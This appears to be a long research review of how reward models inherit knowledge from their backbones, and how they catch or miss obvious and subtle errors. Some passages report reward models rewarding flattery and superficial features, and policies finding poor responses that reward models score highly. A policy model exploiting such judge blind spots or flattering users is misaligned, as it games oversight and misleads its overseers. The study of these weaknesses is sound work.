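Yang and colleagues also used their reward models to choose among up to 405 responses per prompt, and scored the choices with a separate "gold" reward model. The Mistral-based model with the text loss reached a gold score of about 1.5, and the ordinary one reached 0.5. The gold model is also a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, so it may miss the same errors as the Mistral-based models it was used to evaluate.

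### The same backbone read in two ways

Scalar and implicit reward models offer a useful comparison, because they can share the backbone, the preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in whether the score comes from a reward head or from the response's probabilities. Razin and colleagues, who call the scalar type "explicit", trained both from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their average accuracies in per cent were:

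| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

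Implicit models did worse when the responses resembled the training data in meaning but not in wording. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on specific tokens. Training an implicit model to reward a response means raising the probability of its tokens, and the probabilities at each position must add up to one. If the chosen response begins with "Yes", raising the probability of "Yes" lowers the probability of "Sure", although the two mean the same. A scalar model avoids this because its score depends on the hidden state of the finished response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

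Razin and colleagues tested scalar and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as better, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight responses, the scalar models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. An accuracy that far below chance means training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Real datasets contain far more than eight responses, which presumably makes the effect weaker. Razin and colleagues also proved a version of the result for single-token responses and a frozen backbone. In that setting, an implicit model stays at 50% on tokens it never saw in training, while a scalar model can rank them correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

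After training on chat, however, the implicit models were 10 points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Implicit models therefore do not always make poorer use of their backbone. Since accuracy can differ by 10 points in either direction with the same backbone and data, a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to what its backbone knows.

### Verifying without being able to generate

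Razin and colleagues tested another explanation for the weakness of implicit models. An implicit reward model is still a language model, and training makes chosen responses more likely. According to this explanation, the model has to learn to write correct answers to recognise them, which is harder than only learning to recognise them.

An implicit reward model can rank answers correctly and still rarely produce a correct one, because its reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the reference model's. To score correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin δ, the trained model needs to raise the probability of correct answers by a factor of at most about e^(δ/β), where β is the scaling constant in the implicit reward. If that factor is 10 and the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model can rank every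 answer correctly while producing a correct one only once in a hundred billion. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any task that sorts answers into correct and incorrect, but not that ordinary training will find it.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route is easy to check by confirming that each step follows an existing connection, but no known method finds such routes quickly in every graph. Each prompt described a graph. The chosen response listed the graph's points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response used an order that didn't. Both reward models started from Pythia-1B, a small open language model.

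On new graphs, the scalar model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit model 99.3%. When the researchers asked the implicit model to produce cycles, it failed on every graph, including those it had trained on. The need to generate therefore can't explain why implicit models usually rank responses less accurately than scalar models. The difficulty of generation may still affect how well a policy trained with DPO writes.

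The experiment shows that a small model can learn to reject wrong answers to problems it can't solve. It doesn't show that Pythia-1B inherited this ability from pre-training, because the training pairs covered exactly this task, with correct labels, and the wrong answers all failed in the same way.

### Which features move the score

The experiments so far compare scores, but researchers can also look inside a reward model for the features that raise or lower its score. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then guess what each feature stands for from the texts in which it is active. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) applied this method to six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's preference data. Each dictionary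 had about 32,000 features. Riggs estimated the features' effects on the score, then removed the 300 with the largest estimates one at a time to measure their effects directly.

Several of the influential features were superficial. One activated on "I don't know" and lowered the score. Others activated on parts of web addresses, and a response with a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Riggs also notes features that looked more desirable, such as one for staying on topic.

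The data can explain some of this. A commenter on the study counted web addresses in Anthropic's pairs and found 940 in which only the rejected response contained one, against 199 in which only the chosen response did. A head that penalises addresses is therefore right in 83% of those pairs. The concepts of a polite exchange and a web address, however, probably came from GPT-J. Riggs suggests that most features of a reward model come from pre-training and that preference training mainly changes how they affect the score, but calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. Testing it would require running the same analysis on GPT-J before and after preference training.

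The study probably exaggerates how crude reward models are. Riggs analysed only the 2,000 pairs with the largest difference in score, where crude features are likely to dominate, and the reward model was weak even by the standards of the time. In most tests, removing the features also left part of the score difference between the two responses unexplained. The remainder could come from finer judgements, including judgements of accuracy, or from other superficial features that the search missed.

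### Does a small head mean that judging is easy?

The essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) draws an optimistic conclusion from the small size of the reward head. A reward model is often just a linear layer or a small network on top of a capable language model. If so little is enough to turn the model's knowledge into good judgement, the essay argues, then judging outcomes must be easier than acting well and should carry over more reliably to new situations.

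The reward head does only the last step of the computation, and the backbone does the rest with billions of parameters, so the size of the head is little evidence of how hard the task is. A language model's output layer is also linear. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that token's weights, the same operation the reward head uses, and predicting the next line of a proof can still be hard.

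A better test is to freeze the backbone and train only a small head on top of it. When Yang and colleagues did this with Gemma 2B, the model reached 62.2% on Unified-Feedback with 8,000 pairs and 63.8% with 400,000, a gain of only 1.6 points from fifty times as much data. Ordinary training on the larger set reached 72.1%. The information that the small head lacked was either missing from the hidden states or in a form that the head couldn't use. However, Gemma 2B is a small backbone, and Razin and colleagues cite other work in which a reward model with a frozen backbone performed competitively, so whether a small head is enough seems to depend on the backbone.

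A small head that does well may still have learned something other than good judgement. For example, penalising web addresses is easy to learn and improves accuracy on Anthropic's data. The inherited value biases that Christian and colleagues measured reach the score through the same head. The essay's argument also requires that the feature easiest to read from the hidden states is the one people care about, and the size of the head is no evidence for that.

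### Weak labels and strong backbones

If a strong backbone already has a robust sense of which answers are better, then rough labels should be enough to bring it out. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to test this in 2023, under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model learns from correct labels and then labels new data, mistakes included. A larger model trains on those labels, and researchers compare it with an identical model trained on correct ones. The usual measure, which *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) also uses, is the share of the performance gap recovered:

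$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. If the teacher is 65% accurate, the ceiling is 75% and the student reaches 67%, the student has recovered 20% of the gap.

Reward modelling did badly on this test. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the share recovered rarely exceeded 20% for ChatGPT reward modelling, while the largest students often recovered more than half on standard language tasks. The ceiling shows that the larger models could have ranked responses much better, but training on a weak model's labels left most of that ability unused. This counts against the idea that good judgement is easy to elicit from a capable backbone, but it isn't decisive, because a weak teacher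 makes systematic mistakes and a capable student can learn to copy them.

Newer experiments on public datasets give higher and much less consistent figures. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used teachers with 1 to 2 billion parameters and students with 8 billion, on three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. With plain training, Llama students recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap between their teacher and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on correct labels. Qwen students did worse than their teachers on three of the six datasets. The percentages are hard to interpret because the gaps were small. Dividing each Llama student's gain by the share it recovered gives a gap of only about 2 to 5 points for a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The larger model surely knows much more than that gap suggests. Either the correct label in these datasets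 seldom depends on that extra knowledge, or the labels are too noisy to show it.

Le and colleagues then tested each student on the other two datasets in its category. The plain students still beat their teachers in 22 of 24 cases, so a stronger backbone helped on unfamiliar data. But on average they fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling, compared with 1.0 point on the dataset they had trained on. Weak labels explain only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The rest remained when the training labels were correct, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset. Some of it may reflect annotators who wanted different things, which more knowledge in the backbone would not fix.

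Distorted features may account for another part. Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving the final layer's hidden states away from those of a frozen copy of the backbone. For a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised the student's advantage over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. Stopping training early also helped, but less. The penalty worked best at the weakest of three settings, so some change to the backbone was useful. It failed in other cases, including a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 that scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's pairs.

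The clearest evidence that pre-training supplies the student's ability comes from varying the amount of pre-training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) used 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pre-training. Each copy was frozen and given a linear head trained on labels from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The earliest copies did not beat the teacher, but later ones did, and student accuracy closely followed how well a linear classifier could separate better from worse responses in the same hidden states. For Pythia on harmlessness data, this separability explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. A strong correlation is not surprising, since both measurements fit a linear function to frozen states, but it does suggest that the weak teacher's labels were good enough for the head to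 learn much of what it could from those states.

Accuracy then stopped rising and fluctuated, although pre-training continued. Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the teacher's labels. The later copies had been trained on more text and presumably contained more knowledge, but a linear head trained on those labels didn't turn it into better scores.

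## Obvious errors, subtle errors and how often each is caught

Whether an error is obvious depends partly on the judge, which may be a person, a language model or a reward model. A chemist notices a wrong boiling point that someone who never studied chemistry would miss. An error is obvious to a judge that can find it just by reading the prompt and the response, and subtle to one that must also recall a fact that isn't in the text or redo a step.

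This definition depends on what it takes to find the error, not on whether the judge finds it. If "subtle" meant "missed", every reward model would miss subtle errors by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

### Three meanings of "subtle"

People call an error subtle for at least three reasons. The wrong response may differ from a right one by only a character or two. It may rest on a false statement that only someone who knows the relevant fact would notice. Or it may contain one faulty step in otherwise coherent reasoning.

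Take a question from the MATH benchmark. Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes, which are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. How likely is the sum to be even? There are 36 possible combinations. The sum is even if both numbers are odd (25 combinations) or if both are 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Here are four wrong answers:

- "Jesse is even whenever Paul is prime, so the sum chooses six." This is nonsense, and a judge needs no mathematics to reject it.
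- A correct solution whose last line reads "26/36 = 13/19". It differs from a right answer by one character.
- A solution that lists the first six primes as 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 and concludes that the sum is always even. The reasoning is fine, but the judge has to know that 2 is a prime.
- A solution that lists the primes correctly, notes that only one of them is even, and infers that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even. The calculation that follows contains no further mistake and gives 25/36. The judge has to notice that Paul and Jesse can both choose 2.

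These errors make different demands on a reward model. Changing one character may barely move the backbone's hidden state, and Hong and colleagues showed that a pair with nearly identical hidden states hardly trains the head. Whether the model notices the missing prime depends on what the backbone learned in pre-training. To find the faulty step, the judge has to go through the cases again, and knowing more facts about primes doesn't help. Anyone who checks the arithmetic finds the 13/19 in seconds, but an error that is easy for a person to catch may be hard for a reward model, and the reverse.

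### Errors from weak and strong models

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the language model Qwen2.5-72B acted as a verifier, judging whether answers were correct without seeing the answer key. On one probability problem, it rejected a wrong solution from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o. Llama had correctly stated that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. While rejecting this solution, the verifier worked out the correct answer, 13/18. Although it could solve the problem, it accepted GPT-4o's wrong answer of 25/36.

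The verifiers in this study are ordinary instruction-tuned models that write their reasoning and then a verdict. They are generative reward models in the broad sense, but nobody trained them on preference pairs for this task. The results are therefore mainly evidence about how well a backbone can tell good responses from bad ones before such training.

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models both write and verify answers, using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 ordinary-language reasoning problems, 64 times each. The verifiers then judged eight of each 64 answers, four right and four wrong where possible. A verifier's true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its true-negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

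Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison of their errors with those of weak models would mix up the effects of model strength and problem difficulty. To avoid this, the researchers measured true-negative rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each model and averaged the results over eight such draws.

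Verifiers recognised correct answers well. Most true-positive rates were above 0.7, and they approached 1 for answers from the strongest models. But true-negative rates fell steeply as the model writing the answers got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The decline appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. It also held for two models that reason at length before answering, for a verifier with 235 billion parameters, and for two other wordings of the instructions.

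A drop of this size makes a verifier nearly useless as a filter. Suppose half of all answers are right and the verifier accepts 95% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, about 75% of the answers it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17%, about 53% are right, compared with 50% with no filter.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of errors each model makes. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The stronger the model, the fewer of its wrong answers had such a flaw. This category is broader than obvious errors as defined here, because noticing a basic factual mistake takes some knowledge. The analysis also compares models, so it doesn't show directly that verifiers rejected particular answers because of these flaws. The two solutions to the primes problem fit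 the explanation, but they are only one example.

Other factors may contribute. Where the answer key is wrong, a strong model will often give the true answer, and a good verifier will accept what the key counts as an error. Restricting the comparison to problems that every model "got wrong" would keep such cases in. Verifiers may also share blind spots with related models, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how trained reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and found that they tended to rank responses from their own backbone, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held whichever preference data the developers had used, so reward models seem to inherit this preference too. But such a slight preference can hardly explain a fall from 68%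 to 17%, and the decline also affected verifiers from other families.

### When a rejection does not mean that the judge found the error

The verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty, except in the two long-reasoning models, which also rejected more wrong answers on easier problems. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. When the verifier's own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections involved this kind of mistake.

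True-negative rates are harder to interpret when a verifier judges answers by comparing them with its own. If it solves a hard problem incorrectly, it will still reject most wrong answers because they differ from its own wrong answer. The rate counts these rejections as caught errors, even though the verifier never found the mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, the verifier may instead accept a wrong answer, because there are few options and its own wrong choice may be the same one.

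Verifiers that solved more problems were generally better judges, but being able to solve a problem didn't guarantee that they would notice an error in someone else's solution. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving ability and balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, even for the better solvers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1.

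On fairly easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to filter answers cut the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The weaker model gained more because more of its errors were the kind GPT-4o catches. (This differs from the generation–verification gap, which measures how much a model gains from its own judgements.) For the strongest models, filtering added at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

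Judging whether a single solution is correct is also harder than comparing two. Qwen2.5-72B might have preferred a correct solution over GPT-4o's wrong one if it had seen both. The acceptance rates therefore don't measure how often a reward model would rank a wrong answer above a right one, but they suggest that the risk grows as the policy improves.

### Planted and natural errors

Subtle errors are hard to collect for a test set because someone has to establish that a plausible answer is wrong. It is easier to tell a language model to write an answer with a mistake in it. Malik and colleagues used both methods for the factuality part of their benchmark, taking some responses from models that were simply answering the question and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. One wrong answer to a question about Test and one-day cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.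 Another has each team playing at least four innings in a Test match instead of two.

The researchers then tried three versions of the test, with wrong answers that were all natural, all planted, or a mixture. Reward models did worst on the natural errors. Malik and colleagues conclude that reward models are good at detecting planted errors, but don't report the size of the difference. The final test set combines roughly 210 natural and 270 planted cases, because natural errors alone would have made it too small.

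A likely reason is that a language model has to be able to recognise an error to plant it deliberately, whereas a natural error may be one that the model could not distinguish from the truth. If a reward model's backbone learned from similar text, the reward model may miss the same error. Inherited knowledge would then help a good deal with planted errors and much less with natural ones.

Accuracy on planted errors therefore probably overstates how often a reward model catches the mistakes of a policy trying to answer correctly. This affects many benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, which tests judgement of code by pairing correct programs with buggy versions.

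Even the natural errors in this test are ones that strong language models can detect, so the subtlest factual errors are missing. GPT-4o first sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each group of four, and the researchers discarded the groups on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. If neither model noticed an error, the response containing it could not serve as a wrong answer and might even have been used as the right one.

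### Scores by type of error

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of them, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the right one highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The sixth category covers questions with several correct answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the models that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, including Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the highest average. Newer models may well score higher.

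| Model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
| Scalar model trained by the researchers (Llama 3.1 70B) | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

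Models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, partly because of the format. A reward model that picks the right response out of four 84.6% of the time has a pairwise accuracy between 84.6% and 94.9% on the same responses. It is 84.6% if all three wrong responses outscore the right one whenever the model fails, and 94.9% if only one does.

The wrong responses in the Focus category answer a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. For example, one prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the bombing's effect on post-war international relations. Such a response can be fluent and accurate, and its only fault is that it doesn't answer the prompt. The best trained reward models catch nearly all of these errors, but they do clearly worse on factual errors and worse still on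 mathematics.

An error that is obvious to one judge can be subtle to another, even when finding it takes no outside knowledge. In the precise instructions category, each prompt contains a requirement such as "Answer without the letter u", and the wrong responses break it. A short script or a patient reader could find the violation, yet this is the hardest category for every model in the table. One likely reason is that language models process text as tokens, so they don't have direct access to the letters within a word.

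The preference data also affects which errors a reward model catches. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same backbone, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with two different datasets. The Skywork dataset has 80,000 pairs. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and was made for Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. On Focus, the best model trained on Skywork data scored 92.3% and the best one trained on Tulu data scored 76.2%. On Factuality, the Tulu data did better, with 75.4% against 62.5% for Skywork. Every run started with the same backbone knowledge, so the 13-point difference in catching factual errors must come from the preference training.

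Scores on mathematics depended more on the backbone. With both datasets combined, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model ten times the size, scored 69.9%. The Qwen models are strong at mathematics, so the reward model plausibly inherited some of that ability.

These categories also differ in how well they predict practical results. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses in a range of tasks, a model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it picked. Of the six categories, Factuality had the strongest correlation.

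### Forty backbones trained on the same data

To see how much the choice of backbone matters, Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 instruction-tuned chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same small public preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, with the same batch size and number of passes through the data. They tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone so that a poor setting wouldn't disadvantage any of them, and used validation data to pick the best saved copy of each reward model.

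Llama 3 models were the usual backbone at the time, used by about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024. Ahrabian and colleagues grouped their backbones into three size ranges and compared the best in each with the Llama model in that range. The best backbone scored 3% to 14% higher, in relative terms. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently outscored Llama. Some backbones also did better than Llama under a different training objective, in which the reward model predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

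Picking the best model after seeing the results somewhat exaggerates such gains, because the top score is partly due to luck. Still, the choice of backbone clearly matters, and general ability seems to explain much of the difference. For many of 33 standard benchmarks, a language model's score correlated at 0.8 or higher with the accuracy of the reward model built on it. The most consistent predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

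Pre-training text may also matter. The researchers estimated how familiar each backbone was with code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a question-and-answer site. Adding these estimates to a formula for predicting reward-model accuracy cut its average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. Some of that improvement could be overfitting, since there were ten predictors and only 40 models.

However, the backbone hardly mattered on RewardBench's Chat section, where all 40 reward models got about 90–95% of the 358 pairs right.

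### Before and after instruction tuning

Because all 40 backbones were chat models, the comparison doesn't separate what they learned in pre-training from what they learned afterwards. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore also built reward models on Llama-3.1-8B, which has only been pre-trained, and on versions of it with further training. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, with Meta's instruction-tuned version in the right-hand column.

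| Section of RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| Chat Hard | 53.7 | 68.2 |
| Safety | 64.7 | 84.6 |
| Reasoning | 79.1 | 84.7 |

On Chat, the pre-trained backbone was nearly as good as the instruction-tuned one. On Chat Hard, it was barely above chance, and instruction tuning added 14.5 points. Instruction tuning also added almost 20 points on Safety, which tests whether a reward model prefers refusals for dangerous requests and real answers for harmless ones. So with this preference data, much of the ability to make harder judgements came from training after pre-training.

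Supervised instruction tuning seems to account for most of the gain. In the Tulu 3 series, which also starts from Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model built from the version with only this training averaged 84.2%, compared with 72.9% for the one built from the pre-trained backbone. Reward models built from the later versions, which added preference training and then reinforcement learning, averaged lower, at 81.6% and 80.2%.

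Instruction tuning could add new abilities or make existing ones easier to reach with a small preference dataset. A similar comparison by Malik and colleagues supports the second explanation, at least for factual knowledge. They used about 350,000 pairs from the combined Skywork and Tulu data. Each cell in the table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 for the pre-trained backbone, followed by the instruction-tuned one.

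| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.0 / 74.3 | 69.9 / 74.7 |
| Mathematics | 61.2 / 61.7 | 68.3 / 71.6 |
| Precise instructions | 36.2 / 44.4 | 36.2 / 44.4 |
| Safety | 82.7 / 89.6 | 83.1 / 79.8 |
| Focus | 83.2 / 90.7 | 80.8 / 81.4 |

For Llama, instruction tuning added only 2.3 points on factual errors and half a point on mathematics. It helped more with following instructions, refusing dangerous requests and keeping to the question, which a model could be expected to learn from example conversations. The gap on Safety was 7 points, compared with 20 in the other study, perhaps because a larger preference dataset can teach much of what instruction tuning otherwise would. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests. But it suggests that a reward model's ability to catch factual and mathematical errors comes mostly from pre-training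 and preference data, and that instruction tuning matters more for judging whether a response does what the user asked.

### Judgement, or length and style?

The high scores on Chat may be weak evidence of judgement. In most of its pairs, Lambert and colleagues matched a response from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model. In 100 of them, the better response is from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one is from Alpaca 7B, an early and far smaller model. Such responses differ in accuracy, but they can also differ in length, formatting and fluency, and a reward model could rank them correctly by any of these.

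Several results suggest that reward models rely on shortcuts. Scores barely varied among 40 models, though the largest had about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the pairs tested understanding, more capable backbones should do better on them, as they do elsewhere in the benchmark. Of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, 319 come from a test designed to fool language models that act as judges. In many of these, the worse response looks good but answers a different prompt, so surface quality doesn't help identify the better one. The reward model built on the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.9% on Chat but 53.7% on Chat Hard, and one of the leading reward models in 2024 scored 99.4% and 65.1%.

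These results could mean that reward models rank the easy pairs by length and style alone, but a reward model that judged quality accurately but coarsely would also do well when the difference is large and poorly when it is small. The Chat score can't separate the two explanations, because better language models tend to write responses that are both more accurate and more polished. To separate them, researchers would need to compare the Chat score with that of a simple length rule, or use pairs in which style and correctness favor different responses, as in RM-Bench.

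The Reasoning section has a similar weakness. Half of its weight goes to mathematics problems that pair a human-written solution with a wrong one from a language model, so a reward model might pick the right solution by recognizing human writing. If the reward model built on the pre-trained Llama got all of these pairs right that way, it would need only 58% on the code pairs to reach its score of 79.1%. The code pairs are the better test because a program and its buggy version presumably look much alike.

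The Focus results are better evidence that reward models can detect an obvious error for the right reason. In that test, language models wrote all four responses, and three of them answered a different question. A reward model is unlikely to reach 98.4% on such a test by judging style alone, but training on Tulu data gave only 76.2%, so reward models don't acquire even this ability automatically. High accuracy on a fixed test set also doesn't mean that every plainly bad response gets a low score. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarially trained policies can find poor responses that even large reward models score highly.

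## Errors beyond what the underlying model knows or can work out

A reward model often has to score answers that its underlying model could not have written. For example, InstructGPT's reward models scored a policy almost thirty times their size. A reward model will miss the errors a stronger policy makes on hard questions if it can only judge answers its underlying model could have produced, but it may catch some of them if checking an answer is easier than finding one.

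### When checking is easier than answering

Sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Filling in a grid can take a long search, but anyone who knows the rules can check a finished one by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. The Hamiltonian cycle task that Razin and colleagues used is similar, and their 1-billion-parameter model learned to check routes without being able to find any.

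Suppose a response gives 1987 as the year a little-known drug was first approved. Nothing in the response shows whether the year is right, so if the judge has never come across the date, checking it is no easier than supplying it. Related knowledge sometimes helps. If the judge knows that the manufacturer was founded in 1995, it can reject 1987, but it can't choose between 1997 and 1998.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) describe the difference between checking an answer and producing one as computational in cases like sudoku and factual in cases like the approval date. They add an aesthetic kind, since people can recognise great prose without being able to write it. They also note that people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it. A judge may therefore recognise a fact that it can't recall, which weakens the argument that checking a fact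 requires knowing it.

Mathematical proofs are harder to judge than sudoku solutions because the judge has to understand every step. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) tested this on olympiad problems by showing language models a correct solution next to a wrong one that contained an obvious fallacy. Only DeepSeek and o3-mini beat chance at telling them apart, by 7% and 2%. Differences in style didn't help the models either, even though the correct solutions came from a website and the wrong ones from language models. Newer models may well do better.

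### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a formal measure of how much a judge can improve a set of answers. Let f be the model that writes the answers and J(f) its average score, which is simply its accuracy if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A judge g rates each answer, and a weight w turns the rating into a decision about how much that answer should count. The reweighted distribution f[w(g)] gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times its weight. The generation–verification gap is the resulting gain:

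$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(g)]\big) - J(f)$$

In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers the judge accepts and 0 for the rest. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct and 30 wrong. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 36/66, or 54.5%, so the gap is 14.5 points. A judge that accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate would have a gap of zero, however strict it was.

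The gap also depends on how much room the model has to improve. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest possible gain. In the example, the gain is 14.5 out of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is 24%.

Dividing by the available room still doesn't isolate the quality of the judge. Suppose the same judge, with the same acceptance rates, checks a model that is right 80% of the time. Of 100 answers, it accepts 72 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers rises to 87.8%. The gap shrinks to 7.8 points but the relative gap grows to 39%, even though the judge is no better at telling right from wrong.

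### How the gap changes with pre-training

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models that judge their own answers. They used only pre-trained models, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, so the results give some evidence of what a backbone can do before tuning. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and judged each answer once. In one method, the model labelled an answer "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability of "correct" was the score. In others, it wrote out some reasoning before giving a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10, or compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

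When models reasoned before grading, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Some of the growth may come from the arithmetic effect above, since models with more pre-training also solve more problems. Song and colleagues found better evidence by using different models to write and judge answers. The gap rose with the judge's pre-training when the answers were held fixed, and fell as the writing model got stronger when the judge was held fixed. Zhou and colleagues later found a similar fall with instruction-tuned verifiers.

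In the smallest models, including Llama-2 7B and two Qwen models with half a billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of judging, even though these models solved some problems. One method uses the probability of "correct" as the score and, like a scalar reward model, involves no written reasoning. In a separate comparison with the best cut-off for each method, one of the small Qwen models gained 3.4 points from it. The same method gave no gain for some larger models, including Qwen-1.5 32B, while written reasoning always gave one.

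The table shows accuracy and the gap, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on two other tasks. One is a set of 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The other is Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions like those people type into a search engine.

| Parameters | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Factual accuracy | Factual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
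| 7 billion | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 8.8 | 17.0 | 41.5 | 0.3 |

Models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to factual questions, regardless of model size. Song and colleagues expected this, reasoning that a model either learned the relevant fact in training or didn't.

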